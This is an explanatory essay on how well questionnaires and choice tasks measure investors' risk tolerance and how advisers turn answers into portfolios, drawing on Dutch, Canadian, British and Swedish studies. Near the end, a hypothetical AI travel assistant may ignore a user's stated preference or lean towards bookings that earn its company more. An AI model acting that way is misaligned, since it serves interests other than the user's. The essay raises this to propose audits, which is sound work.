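Random error doesn't explain why the choice tasks predicted financial behaviour so poorly. The team had two versions of all but one measure and used them to correct for error with Gillen and colleagues' ORIV method. The correction raised the correlations among the three lists of choices from 0.29–0.45 to 0.60–0.88. The lists therefore measured much the same thing, but what they measured had little to do with how people managed their money.

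Confusion about the choice tasks may explain more of their weak link to behaviour. Bokern and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 1,114 people who made no detectable mistakes and gave the instructions the top rating for clarity. In this group, scoring one standard deviation higher on a choice task went with a 2 to 10 percentage point higher chance of owning investments, compared with 13 points for the self-rating about money. The researchers conclude that complexity is not the main problem, because predictions of the other behaviours improved little. But investing is the behaviour that matters most to an adviser, and the best choice task came close to the self-rating in predicting it. Wealth may account for some of the improvement for investing, since the researchers list income and wealth among the controls for the full sample but not for the smaller one.

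### Studies that found little or nothing

Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk*, found much less encouraging results. They assigned each of 1,122 members of a Dutch survey panel either to give self-ratings or to do one of four choice tasks. Participants also reported their savings, risky investments, investment property, financial insurance, health insurance excess and self-employment.

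The researchers tested six measures against these six behaviours, and none of the 36 tests was significant, even at the lenient 10% level. Chance would normally produce three or four significant results at that level. The published analysis recorded only whether each self-rating was above 5, which discards information. However, a 2019 version of the paper by Charness, Garcia and colleagues used the full scale and also found no significant links.

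Yet most of the same measures predicted how participants invested an imaginary €100 fund, and several predicted whether they chose a fixed or variable mortgage in a staged decision. The measures were related to choices in similar tasks, but the study did not detect a link with real-life behaviour.

*Temporal stability, cross-validity, and external validity of risk preferences measures* (Galizzi, Machado and Miniaci, 2016) reports "mixed evidence" from 661 British adults, who did two paid choice tasks and gave three self-ratings. No measure was significantly linked to more than two of eight self-reported behaviours. One choice task was linked to having a private pension, the other to eating fruit and vegetables regularly, and a self-rating to heavy drinking. Menkhoff and Sakha (2017) tested members of 760 rural households in Thailand. According to Bokern and colleagues, no measure in that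 study was significantly linked to more than three of eleven reported behaviours, and the links were small.

The largest study, by contrast, supports asking people about risk. Beauchamp, Cesarini and Johannesson (2017) asked 11,418 Swedish twins to rate themselves and answer hypothetical lottery questions. According to Bokern and colleagues, the answers were strongly linked to most of the five behaviours studied, and the links grew substantially after correction for measurement error. The study included no paid choices, so it does not show that asking works better than paid gambles.

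### Why the results differ

Differences in the number of participants explain much of the disagreement. Dividing each effect in Bokern and colleagues' study by the standard deviation of the behaviour gives a rough correlation. The highest for a recorded behaviour is about 0.25, between the career self-rating and self-employment. Most of the other significant links between self-ratings and recorded behaviour fall between 0.06 and 0.20. Small studies will often miss correlations this modest. The next table shows how often a study of each size would detect a true correlation of 0.1 at the usual 5% significance level.

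| Study | People in each test | Chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 | Behaviours with a significant link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and colleagues | 250 at most | 35% at most | None of 6 |
| Galizzi and colleagues | 661 at most | 73% at most | At most 2 of 8 for any measure |
| Menkhoff and Sakha | 760 at most | 79% at most | At most 3 of 11 for any measure |
| Bokern and colleagues | About 4,280 in most tests | Over 99% | At least 6 of 7 for self-ratings, at most 3 for choice tasks |
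| Beauchamp and colleagues | 11,418 at most | Over 99% | Most of 5 |

Only 499 participants in the study by Charness and colleagues reported their savings, and about 110 of them also gave self-ratings, which lowers the chance from an already low 35% to about 18%. Only 4% of the panel were self-employed, or about ten of the 250 people who rated themselves. Bokern and colleagues deliberately recruited many self-employed people, who made up 35% of their sample.

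Charness and colleagues found no link between their pooled choice tasks and self-employment, which is better read as a failure to detect a link than as evidence that none exists. They argue that the result is solid because, by their calculation, the tasks had an 82.5% chance of detecting an effect. But they also calculate that they would need 142,857 people for an 80% chance, and both figures can't be right for the same effect.

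Small sample size is a weaker explanation for the British and Thai results, because those studies had a reasonable chance of finding correlations of 0.1. The true links may have been smaller there. In Thailand, self-ratings and hypothetical lottery questions correlated with one another at only 0.09 to 0.36, which suggests a good deal of noise in the answers.

In the Dutch records, correcting for error strengthened existing links but seldom made an insignificant link significant. The other studies would probably have found more links with more participants, even without the correction.

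Reliance on self-reported behaviour doesn't explain why studies fail either, since the Swedish study took only one of its five behaviours from official records. But the Dutch results are harder to dismiss because tax records, unlike the reports of smoking and gambling that Frey and colleagues collected, don't depend on a participant's self-image.

No study covers every measure and every behaviour. Crosetto (2022) set out to fill these gaps by pooling more than three decades of experimental data in an open repository. Choice tasks vary widely, and Bokern and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to tasks they didn't use.

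### Why a plain self-rating might beat a paid gamble

People who rate themselves have more to draw on than people doing a choice task. Economists have usually expected paid choices to be more informative, because people lose no money by rating themselves inaccurately. But when Arslan and colleagues (2020) asked people to explain their self-ratings, the participants recalled voluntary actions with real consequences. Someone who remembers changing careers, lending money to a friend and selling her shares too early is in effect averaging several large decisions, whereas a choice task gives her a few minutes with unfamiliar gambles. Participants in the Dutch study could win at most €186, and Bokern and colleagues suggest that such sums may prompt different thinking from a decision about a pension.

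A self-rating may also cover more kinds of caution. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, tested this with 658 German pupils, nearly all aged 10 to 18. They measured prudence and temperance, two attitudes that the usual score for risk aversion leaves out. Suppose a pupil will have either €100 or €50, with even odds, and must also accept a coin toss for €20 in one of the two cases. A prudent pupil takes the toss in the €100 case, where she can better afford to lose. A temperate pupil who must accept two such tosses prefers one in each case to both in the same case.

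Schneider and Sutter calculated pupils' risk aversion, prudence and temperance from 18 choices between a sure sum and an even chance of more or less money. A simple score for risk aversion was linked to four of eleven self-reported behaviours, and a general self-rating was linked to six, though some of these links were significant only at the lenient 10% level. More prudent pupils reported fewer unhealthy habits and less compulsive phone use, whereas risk aversion had no clear link with either. When the researchers controlled for prudence and temperance, the self-rating was no longer significantly linked to health behaviour or demand for insurance.

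This result weakens the case that answers predict behaviour better than choices do. The pupils' choices contained useful information about their behaviour, but the usual scoring method lost it by reducing the choices to a single number. The study can't settle the question for investors, since few pupils have managed much money and all the behaviour was self-reported. It does suggest that researchers should try scoring choice tasks in more than one way before giving up on them.

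A third possibility is that self-ratings predict behaviour better than choice tasks partly because they measure more than risk tolerance. Charness and colleagues point out that real decisions also depend on how risky people think an option is, on other members of the household and on advice. They cite a figure that 56% of American households consult financial professionals. A choice task removes these influences by stating the odds and making the person choose alone. A self-rating that draws on past decisions includes them, so it could mix risk tolerance with risk capacity and risk perception, which an adviser is supposed to assess separately.

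### Whether a self-rating only restates behaviour

If people rate their willingness to take risks by recalling what they have done, it is unsurprising that their ratings correlate with their past behaviour. For example, a woman who runs her own business may call herself willing to take career risks because she runs it. A researcher who already knows that she runs a business then learns little from her answer.

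The dates in the Dutch study strengthen this objection. The records describe participants' finances and jobs on 1 January 2020, and participants answered the surveys four to five months later. "Predict" here therefore means that the answers correlated with earlier behaviour. Of the ratings for different areas of life, the career rating had the strongest link with self-employment and the money rating had the strongest link with owning investments, which also fits the objection.

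But restatement can't easily explain all the links. People who said they were willing to take risks with their health also had less in savings and were more likely to be self-employed. It seems unlikely that they based their answers about health on their savings. The health rating was half as strongly linked to self-employment as the career rating was, as we would expect if self-ratings combine a general disposition with memories of particular decisions. However, it was about as strongly linked to savings as the money rating was. Some of these links could also arise if people who start businesses get into the habit of describing themselves as bold.

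A better test would ask people to rate their willingness to take risks before they face a decision. Researchers could survey employees who have never owned shares or run a business, then check several years later who had bought shares or started a business. The employees would have to base their ratings on other experiences, so any link between the ratings and later behaviour would be a real forecast. This test also matters to an adviser whose client has just inherited her first large sum, because the adviser can't inspect her investment record as he could for a client with twenty years of investments.

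A measure that perfectly predicted the choices investors make without advice would also predict their mistakes, so an adviser could not rely on it alone to decide what to recommend.

### Predicting a group and predicting one person

The 11-percentage-point difference in owning investments is useful for comparing groups but nearly useless for judging one person. In the first Dutch survey, the average self-rating about money was 4.3 on an 11-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.45. Each extra point on the scale therefore went with a chance of owning investments that was about 4.5 percentage points higher (11 ÷ 2.45). The table assumes that this relationship is linear and that the average person has a 30% chance of owning investments.

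| Self-rating about money | Chance of owning investments | Best guess about one person | How often that guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | Doesn't own any | 11% |
| 2 | 20% | Doesn't own any | 20% |
| 4 | 29% | Doesn't own any | 29% |
| 6 | 38% | Doesn't own any | 38% |
| 8 | 47% | Doesn't own any | 47% |
| 10 | 56% | Owns some | 44% |

Of 1,000 people who answered 0, about 110 would own investments, compared with about 560 of 1,000 who answered 10. That difference would be useful to a bank deciding where to advertise a share fund.

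Suppose an adviser has to guess whether each person owns investments. Without the ratings, her best guess is that nobody does, which is wrong for 30% of people. The ratings should change her guess only for people who answered 9 or 10, which adds about three correct guesses per 1,000 people if ratings follow a bell curve. The correlation behind these figures is about 0.24, so the self-rating explains about 6% of the variation in who owns investments. These figures overstate how well an adviser could predict ownership, because the 11 points include a correction for random error that is still present in the ratings she sees.

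Self-ratings are more closely linked to behaviour than choice tasks are, but they are also harder to turn into a portfolio, as Bokern and colleagues acknowledge. A choice task can yield a value of γ for the risky-share formula, whereas nobody knows what value of γ corresponds to a self-rating of 6 out of 10.

The same limits would apply to an AI assistant. Suppose that 30% of its users accept short connections, and that a self-rating of willingness to risk a delay predicts this as well as the Dutch rating predicts owning investments. The company running the assistant could use the ratings to estimate how many users would reject a new default. But a traveller who answered 8 would still turn down short connections slightly more often than she accepted them, so the assistant should ask her before booking one. It could ask what she did the last time she had the choice, since self-ratings seem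 to draw on such memories. If she has never had to change planes, the assistant should treat her rating as a guess.

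## What is lost between the client's answer and the portfolio

A scoring sheet or an adviser has to convert a client's answers about risk tolerance into a portfolio, so a client who describes herself accurately can still end up with the wrong investments. Critics of suitability questionnaires most often quote the finding that they typically explain less than 15% of the variation in how much of their portfolios investors hold in risky assets. Klement mainly blames the way firms design the questions, but it's impossible to tell from this figure alone whether the questions or the conversion are at fault.

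The percentage of variation in clients' allocations to shares that a questionnaire explains depends on how closely portfolios follow the answers, whatever the questionnaire's accuracy. Suppose a firm replaces its questionnaire with a coin toss, and its advisers always put 70% in shares after heads and 30% after tails. The coin explains all of the variation, although it measures nothing about the clients. A perfect measure of risk tolerance that the advisers never read may explain almost none of it.

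### How a 40-point gap fits with 13%

Klement's main source is *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014), a study of Canadian investors that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2017. Its main analysis covers 186,105 clients of 5,163 advisers who sold mutual funds. When clients joined, they chose one of six levels of risk tolerance, each with a short description and examples of suitable investments. The advisers also recorded each client's age, income, net worth, investment horizon and financial knowledge.

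The advisers responded to the answers. Clients with the lowest stated risk tolerance had about 40% of their portfolios in shares on average, and those with the highest had about 80%. Yet risk tolerance and all the other recorded characteristics together explained only 13.1% of the variation in this proportion.

Both results can be true because few clients are at the extremes. The table starts from 40% for the most cautious clients and adds the differences that Foerster and colleagues estimated between otherwise similar clients.

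| Stated risk tolerance | Proportion of clients | Approximate average risky share |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4.2% | 40% |
| Low | 4.3% | 46% |
| Low to moderate | 8.5% | 57% |
| Moderate | 51.5% | 71% |
| Moderate to high | 19.7% | 74% |
| High | 11.9% | 79% |

More than four fifths of clients are in the top three groups, whose averages are within 9 points of one another. Across all clients, the group averages have a standard deviation of 9.4 points, while individual risky shares have one of 23 points. Explained variation is a ratio of squares:

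share explained = 9.4² ÷ 23² ≈ 17%

The published 13% comes from a somewhat different set of clients and years, but the same arithmetic applies. Within a group, the percentage of a client's portfolio held in risky assets still has a standard deviation of about 21 points. Two clients who both chose "moderate" could easily have 50% and 90% in risky assets.

### What changes when the adviser changes

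When Foerster and colleagues added each client's adviser to the calculation, it explained 31.6% of the variation in the risky share, up from 13.1%. For otherwise similar clients, moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th added 20 percentage points to the risky share. A client would have had to change her answer from "low to moderate" to "high" to produce the same increase.

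Clients who want more risk may choose advisers who favor it, in which case differences between advisers would reflect differences between their clients. To test this, the researchers followed 1,824 clients who had to change advisers because the old one had retired, died or left the business. They compared only the new investments made with each adviser, to exclude holdings left over from the previous one.

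| What the calculation includes | Variation in risky share explained |
|---|---|
| Client's recorded characteristics | 8.9% |
| Adviser's identity | 30.3% |
| Client's identity | 31.3% |
| Recorded characteristics and adviser's identity | 35.1% |
| Client's identity and adviser's identity | 47.5% |

A client's identity covers everything about her that stays the same, recorded or not. Adding the adviser's identity still raises the figure from 31.3% to 47.5%, so the matching of clients to advisers on lasting traits can't explain the adviser's influence.

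In the same table, once the adviser is known, the client's recorded characteristics add about 5 percentage points, whereas the client's identity adds about 17. Clients evidently differ in lasting ways that affect their investments but that the forms mostly miss. Some of these differences may be in risk tolerance that the forms measured badly. Others may be in money held elsewhere, since a client with a cautious account may take plenty of risk with the rest of her savings. The median client in the wider data had only about 27,000 Canadian dollars in these accounts, while 59% reported a net worth above 200,000.

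So the problem lies partly in the clients' answers and partly in how advisers use them. The study can't determine exactly how much each contributes, and more than half of the variation remains unexplained even when the client and adviser are both known.

### Advisers who invest for clients as they do for themselves

Over half the advisers in the Canadian data kept investments at their own firm, so Foerster and colleagues could compare advisers' portfolios with their clients'. An adviser's own risky share was by far the strongest predictor of how much more risk clients took than their characteristics would suggest. Advisers with 10 percentage points more of their own portfolio in shares put about 2.5 points more of their clients' portfolios in shares. Advisers' age and sex explained 2.7% of the variation between advisers. Adding their own risky share raised this to 14.9%, which still leaves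 most of the variation unexplained.

Foerster and colleagues suggest that advisers project their own preferences and beliefs onto clients. The two would call for different remedies. An adviser who enjoys risk may wrongly assume that her clients do too, and a clearer statement of their risk tolerance could correct her. But an adviser who believes that shares are safe in the long run may understand her clients perfectly and still give them more shares than a colleague would, because her perception of risk, rather than theirs, determines the portfolio.

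Advisers' pay and career stage may also affect the portfolio. Advisers in their early sixties put about 10 percentage points more of their clients' money in shares than the youngest advisers did, although the proportion of risky assets in advisers' own portfolios didn't rise with age. The researchers point out that share funds tend to pay higher commissions and that advisers near retirement have less reason to worry about their reputation.

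Advisers may also push all their clients in the same direction. In a separate analysis, Foerster and colleagues studied a change in registration rules that reduced the use of advisers everywhere in Canada except Quebec. They estimate that having an adviser raises a household's risky share by 30 points, plus or minus about 19 points. This may help people who would otherwise be too nervous to invest. The 13% and 32% figures don't reflect a push that affects all clients equally, because they measure only differences between clients.

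### The same client at different firms

Real clients differ in ways that no database records, so giving many advisers the same client is a cleaner test. Baeckström, Marsh and Silvester (2021), in *Variations in Investment Advice Provision*, sent ten short descriptions of fictional millionaires to advisers at about ten British firms, and 129 replied. For each client, the advisers chose among seven portfolios, which held between 19% and 86% in shares. For nine of the ten clients, the advisers' choices covered all seven portfolios.

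One careless adviser is enough to add a portfolio to the list, so the full range overstates how much the advisers disagreed. But the study also found that unmeasured differences between advisers mattered as much as the facts about the clients. The client descriptions included age, wealth, income, experience and similar facts but no statement of risk tolerance, so the advisers had to judge it themselves. They did so in 2014, three years after the Financial Services Authority, then the British regulator, issued guidance as part of a general tightening of the rules on advice.

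A fixed scoring rule would remove the adviser's judgement, but firms' rules differ too. In a 2005 doctoral thesis that Klement cites, D. F. Rice audited 131 American questionnaires and compared the portfolios each would give a client who answered every question as cautiously as possible. The allocation to shares ranged from 0% to 70%. If shares fell by 57% again, that client would lose nothing at one firm and 40% of her money at another.

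Rice found that firms generally gave every question the same weight, even when some clearly mattered more, and never allowed for how confident clients were in their answers. About 11% of the forms just asked clients to pick a risk profile or portfolio. Klement adds that firms seemed to set allocations for their own benefit. The audit is two decades old, so today's forms may be better, but it found an error that no study of a single firm could detect. A firm's questionnaire will explain its clients' portfolios perfectly if the firm always follows its own rule, even if that rule puts the most cautious clients 70% in shares.

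### What "balanced" means to two people

Clients and advisers can also use the same word for different amounts of risk. Kling, König-Kersting and Trautmann (2019) studied this in a Heidelberg laboratory in *Investment Preferences and Risk Perception*. The main experiment had 324 participants, mostly students. Each participant assigned five financial industry labels to ranges on a scale from 0% to 100% in a risky asset. The labels were "very conservative", "conservative income", "balanced", "growth" and "aggressive growth".

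The ranges overlapped widely. For any share between 30% and 60%, each label from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth" seemed right to some participants.

Participants then chose a label to tell an agent how to invest €10 for them. The risky asset had a one in three chance of returning 250% and otherwise lost everything. Everyone also acted as an agent and saw the client's label alongside their own reading of the scale. The share that agents put in the risky asset fell within the client's own range for that label for only 43.8% of clients.

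Many agents didn't try to follow the label, since only 49.3% of decisions fell within the range the agent thought it meant. Even when agents did follow the label as they understood it, 38.4% of the results were outside the client's range, half too high and half too low. These errors cancel out in an average, so a firm that checked only its clients' average risky share would miss them.

In a further experiment, Kling and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to define the words. They told everyone that each label covered a fixed fifth of the scale, from 0–20% for "very conservative" to 80–100% for "aggressive growth". The agents received a bonus of 35% of any profit and bore none of the losses. The comparison group had the same bonus but no shared definitions. The following numbers are calculated from the published percentages, assuming 54 clients in each group.

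| Result | Labels left open | Labels defined |
|---|---|---|
| Agent followed the label, client got what she meant | 12 | 23 |
| Agent followed the label, client did not | 14 | 0 |
| Agent departed from the label, client got what she meant anyway | 10 | 0 |
| Agent departed from the label, client did not | 18 | 31 |
| Clients who got what they meant | 22 (40.7%) | 23 (42.6%) |

Shared definitions eliminated honest misunderstandings, but also the cases in which an agent departed from his own reading of the label and happened to invest within the client's range. With shared definitions, 44% of agents invested more than the client wanted and 13% invested less. With open labels, 30% invested more than their own reading of the label called for and 22% invested less. The bonus seems to have had more influence when the labels were clear. Because the groups were small, the difference in clients'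 success has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the experiment can't rule out a useful overall benefit from defining the terms.

Agents' own tastes mattered much less here than in Canada. Agents invested about 15 points more in the risky asset for each step up in the client's label, but only about 3 points more for each step up in the label they had chosen for themselves. Kling and colleagues think the Canadian result may be stronger partly because clients and advisers select one another. They also suggest that an adviser who receives a vague answer may use her own risk tolerance as her best guess of the client's. If so, some of what looks like projection is a response to poor information, and better questions would reduce it.

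### Professionals given a number

*Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, 2020) tested a numerical risk scale with 408 Swedish finance professionals, 271 of whom invested for clients. The researchers gave each of these professionals a risk level from 1 (no risk) to 4 (maximum return). The professionals then made 25 decisions about dividing money between assets whose payoffs depended on a coin toss.

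Level 1 had an exact solution. Suppose one asset pays 2.40 kronor per krona invested only if a coin lands heads, and another pays 0.80 only if it lands tails. Putting 25% in the first and 75% in the second pays 0.60 kronor per krona either way, so the investor takes no risk.

Professionals took more risk on average at each higher level, but the portfolios for different levels overlapped heavily. A quarter of the portfolios for level 2 were riskier than half of those for level 3. Clients at level 1 wanted no risk at all, yet about a quarter of the portfolios for that level were riskier than a quarter of those for level 3. Ambiguity can't easily explain the failures at level 1. Some professionals may not have worked out how to cancel the risk, while others may have disregarded the instruction.

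Elsewhere on the scale, people did seem to understand the numbers differently. Members of the public who rated their own choices 1 or 2 had taken more risk than professionals who gave the same rating to portfolios they built for clients. At levels 3 and 4, the professionals had taken more. A client who asks for a 3 may therefore get a riskier portfolio than she would rate a 3 herself.

The researchers also wrote a simple investment algorithm that converted each level into a portfolio by a fixed rule. It always eliminated the risk at level 1 and chose the highest expected return at level 4. That made it consistent, but it could not check whether its level 2 portfolio matched what a particular client had in mind.

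### An assistant asked for something cheap

An AI assistant can make the same mistakes even when it correctly understands that a user wants to save money. Suppose the traveller to Lisbon, whose limit is €200, asks for something cheap, and the choice is again between a €130 flight that lands at eleven and a €190 flight that lands at six. If the assistant takes "cheap" to mean the lowest fare, it will book the late flight, but she may have meant any reasonable fare within her limit. Asking her whether price matters wouldn't help, because her request already shows that it does.

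The assistant could instead tell her how it has interpreted the word, for instance by saying that it plans to book the cheapest flight, which costs €130 and lands at eleven. She can correct a price and a time more easily than an adjective, and the arrival time might prompt her to mention her mother's dinner. European investment firms must give clients a statement before a transaction that serves much the same purpose.

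Agreeing on what a request means won't help if the assistant then acts on something else. It may sort flights by price by default, or the company behind it may earn more from some bookings than others. In Kling and colleagues' experiment, agents with a bonus often exceeded a request they understood exactly. The company should check the bookings as well as the assistant's summary of what the user wants. It could change only the stated preference in a request, such as from "cheap" to "convenient", and see whether the booking changes as it should.

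Changing the preference would reveal an assistant that ignored it, but could miss one that leaned towards late flights with every user. Foerster and colleagues could detect the advisers' influence because thousands of advisers leaned in different directions. If one assistant serves every user, the company has no second adviser in its records to compare it with. The company would need to give the same requests to other assistants or to experienced travel agents, and ask users which bookings came closest to what they had meant.

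## Which ways of asking have held up

A firm can also reduce errors by changing the way it asks. A good design gives similar results when people repeat it, agrees with other measures, predicts behaviour, gives similar results when the wording changes, and makes sense to someone who has never studied finance. None of the designs below has passed all five tests. Several change people's answers without necessarily making them more accurate. For example, a chart that makes everyone's answers bolder improves the measurement only if people were answering too cautiously before.

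Much of the recent evidence comes from the Netherlands, where pension funds now have to ask their members how much risk they want.

### The Dutch pension surveys

The Dutch Future Pensions Act replaces promised pensions with pensions that depend on contributions and investment returns, so members bear the investment risk more directly. The act therefore obliges funds to survey members' risk preferences periodically, as van Seumeren and Webers (2026) explain in *Visualisatievoorkeuren in het risicopreferentieonderzoek*. A fund must set a minimum and a maximum level of risk for each age group, which may span at most five years. It bases these levels on the survey, its knowledge of its members and academic research.

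*Risk return preferences in the pension domain*, an older survey of Dutch employees, found that they doubted their financial skills and preferred promised pensions in which they had little say. Only a minority would have chosen to manage their own pension investments.

PGGM, a pension administrator, has run the new surveys for several funds. Its innovation manager describes them in Kortleve (2025), *How much risk are participants willing and able to take*. Members watch a short video and then choose a level of risk from 0 to 10. The screen shows how each choice changes their expected pension and the range of possible outcomes. About 10% of those invited finish the survey. People with debts or low incomes finish less often, so PGGM adjusts its analysis for this.

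PGGM also checks whether people understood the tool. It excludes members who choose a high level of risk but then say in a control question that they want none, which removes about 20% of respondents. The check probably removes some real mistakes, but it doesn't catch members who chose too little risk by mistake, so the result could be too cautious. For example, if 1,000 members chose an average level of 5, and the 200 who failed the check had chosen an average of 8, the average for the remaining 800 would be 4.25.

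Many members also accept a wide range of risk. Someone might choose 5 but be comfortable with anything from 2 to 8. Kortleve considers this useful because a fund can learn from the range how firm the preference is. The wide ranges also fit the evidence that people often know roughly what they want without an exact trade-off in mind. He remains unsure whether the surveys capture what members want or "just what they click at the time".

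### A plain question and a validated module

The simplest design is a single self-rating. Self-ratings are fairly stable, and they predicted behaviour in the Dutch official records better than choice tasks did. However, nobody knows which value of γ a given rating corresponds to.

The wording of a self-rating matters. Alserda (2017), in *Measuring Normative Risk Preferences*, reports a survey of 9,235 members of four Dutch pension funds. Members rated, on a seven-point scale, whether their friends would describe them as careful and whether they were willing to take a risk with their pension contributions. Answers to the pension question had a correlation of 0.71 with a score that combined the survey's other measures, compared with 0.21 for the question about being careful. A fund that can ask only one of these questions should therefore choose the one about pension contributions.

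Falk, Becker and colleagues (2023) built a slightly longer instrument, *The Preference Survey Module*. It combines a general self-rating from 0 to 10 with five questions about imaginary money. The first is a choice between €160 for certain and an even chance of €300 or nothing. The next question lowers the certain sum if the person took it and raises it if she gambled. The researchers had students in Bonn answer many candidate questions and make choices for real money, then kept the combination of questions that best predicted the paid choices.

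"Validated" therefore means that the module agreed with paid choices among students. That agreement may not hold for the wider public, since self-ratings and paid lottery valuations were only weakly related in Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues' American sample. Paid choices are also a questionable standard for financial advice. They were poor predictors of who owned investments in the Netherlands, so the questions that best agree with them may not be the most useful to an adviser.

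### Combining several methods in one score

A composite score averages answers to different kinds of questions as well as parallel ones, in the hope that the weaknesses of each method will cancel out along with the random errors.

The most demanding part of Alserda's survey is a choice between two pension plans, with amounts based on the member's income. For someone who takes home €2,000 a month, plan A pays either €1,200 or €1,400 and plan B either €800 or €1,800. The chance of the higher amount is the same for both plans. It starts at 10% and rises in steps, and the member says when she would switch from A to B.

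In the standard version, the most common switching point was 80%, chosen by 26.5% of members. Someone who prefers A when the chance is 65% and B when it is 80% has a γ between about 1.3 and 2.85. Even if she made no mistake in answering, the risky-share formula, with the market figures used earlier, gives anything from 54% of her money in shares (if her γ is 2.85) to all of it (if her γ is 1.3).

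The survey adds the two self-ratings and a question about dividing pension contributions between bonds with a fixed return of 2% and shares with an expected return of 6%. Alserda combines the answers with item response theory, which estimates how sharply each question separates cautious people from bold ones. For questions with several ordered answers, the usual model is:

chance of answering above a given level = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

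Here θ is the member's risk aversion, measured in standard deviations from the average, b is the risk aversion at which half of people answer above a given response level, and a is how sharply the question separates people. The estimate of a was 6.06 for the pension self-rating and 1.00 for the standard choice between plans. A member whose θ is half a standard deviation above b would answer above that level about 95% of the time on the self-rating, but only about 62% on the choice between plans. The self-rating therefore gets far more weight in the composite.

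The pension self-rating gets so much weight in the composite that the two have a correlation of 0.97. A fund that asked all four questions would rank its members almost exactly as it would if it asked only for the pension self-rating.

Alserda's main evidence for the composite is that age, sex, income, education and similar facts explained 13.5% of its variation, compared with 1.7% for the choice between plans. The composite being less noisy would produce such a gap, but probably doesn't explain all of it. If the choice between plans measured the same thing as the composite with a reliability of 0.25, which is typical of choice tasks, those facts should have explained at least 3.4% of the variation in choices. The composite may also contain something else that differs between groups, such as how men and women tend to describe themselves.

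### A composite still needs a scale

Ranking members isn't enough to choose their portfolios, so Alserda converts the composite into values of γ. The scale of those values comes from the choice between plans, which depends on how the plans are presented. Most members saw the chance of the higher amount rise from 10%. One in ten, chosen at random, saw the same amounts in reverse order, starting from 100%. Average γ was 2.56 in the first group and 3.68 in the second, a difference that would lower the share given by the risky-share formula from 60% to 42%.

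A third group started at 50% and had an average γ of 3.38. Alserda prefers this version because it agreed best with the composite and better suits people who are cautious about pensions. But members of this group couldn't switch at 10% or 30%, as 13% of members did in the standard version, so part of the higher average may come from removing the most risk-tolerant answers.

Members of two funds also took part in a test of whether people allow for income from elsewhere. Half were told that the amounts included the state pension, and half that the same amounts covered only the occupational pension. The second group could take more risk, because they would also receive an almost risk-free state pension. But their measured risk aversion (γ) was slightly higher, by 0.27. Alserda concludes that funds should ask about total retirement income after tax, because that is closest to how members think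 about their pensions.

In *Individual pension risk preference elicitation and collective asset allocation with heterogeneity* (2019), Alserda, Dellaert and colleagues used a similar combination of questions with 7,894 members of five Dutch plans and concluded that the plans invested more safely than members wanted, at a large cost to members. The estimated cost depends heavily on the level of γ, so a method that found members more cautious would lower it, even if it ranked them in the same order.

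### Letting each answer set the next question

Much of a long questionnaire consists of questions whose answers can be predicted from earlier ones. Someone who refuses a mild gamble will almost certainly refuse a riskier one, so an adaptive questionnaire skips the second question and moves to a more useful one.

Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of risk preference elicitation methods and presentation formats*, tested a simple version at the Dutch pension fund for construction workers. Members chose five times between a safer and a riskier pension, each with an even chance of turning out better or worse than expected. Each choice determined the next pair, so there were 32 possible results. Members also picked one pension from a list of four and made six decisions about dividing €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment.

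About 25,000 people received invitations, and 1,601 finished. The sequence and the list of four correlated at about 0.5, which is high for choice tasks. But median γ was 5.6 in the sequence and 3.0 in the list, which the formula converts to risky shares of 28% and 51%. The task with two payment dates correlated at less than 0.1 with either of the others. This is weak evidence against them, because all the payments in that task were certain. The task measures how evenly people want to spread money over time, which reflects risk aversion only by assumption.

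Graphics made almost no difference to measured preferences. Some members saw an ordinary questionnaire, while others played a game in which they steered a boat towards an island that stood for the pension they wanted. The game didn't attract more people either, as 5.5% of those invited to it finished, compared with 8.3% for the questionnaire.

The sequence is vulnerable to careless answers. The researchers estimate that about 34% of manual workers who used the ordinary questionnaire gave the same answer all five times, compared with 14% of office workers. Among manual workers who played the game, the figure was about 25%. Someone who always picks the safer pension gets a γ of 22.7 and a portfolio with 7% in shares. She may be that cautious, or she may have repeated the same answer to finish sooner.

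An earlier analysis of the same survey suggests that careless or confused answers could be common. In *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample*, Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2022) created 10,000 simulated members with known preferences and made some answer at random. The disagreement between methods resembled the real data when at least half answered this way. Random answers could therefore explain the disagreement, but real members might instead have formed a different preference for each task, as the constructed-preference view predicts.

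### How DOSE picks a question

Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) developed a better adaptive method, one that allows for mistakes, in *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*. DOSE starts with a probability for each possible preference, updates these probabilities after every answer, and then selects the question whose answer should be most informative.

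In a simplified example, a member's γ is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4 or 8, and she picks the option that suits her 80% of the time. The program offers her a choice between a guaranteed pension of €1,500 a month and an even chance of €2,000 or €1,250. With the usual utility function, the gamble suits people with a γ of 1 or 2, and the guaranteed pension suits those with a γ of 4 or 8. The question splits the four values evenly, so either answer is informative.

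She takes the certain pension, so the program multiplies the probabilities of 4 and 8 by 0.8 and those of 1 and 2 by 0.2, then rescales all four to add up to 100%. A question that distinguishes 1 from 2 would now be a waste, since neither is likely. The program instead raises the lower amount in the gamble to €1,330, so that someone with a γ of 4 would accept the gamble but someone with a γ of 8 would not, and she accepts it.

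| Possible γ | At the start | After she refuses the first gamble | After she accepts the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 14% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 14% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| 8 | 25% | 40% | 14% |

The construction fund's sequence would have ruled out low values after the first refusal, but DOSE still gives them some probability. If the program repeated the first question and she accepted the gamble this time, 1, 2 and 4 would each have a 31% probability. Her later answers can correct a mistaken one, as long as the program assumes a realistic rate of mistakes.

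In simulations, Chapman and colleagues found that DOSE was about twice as accurate as established methods. They then used it with real payments in a representative survey of 2,000 Americans. Its estimates were more stable over time than those from other methods and took less time to collect. They also showed a stronger link between risk aversion and reasoning ability, which noise in the other methods had partly hidden.

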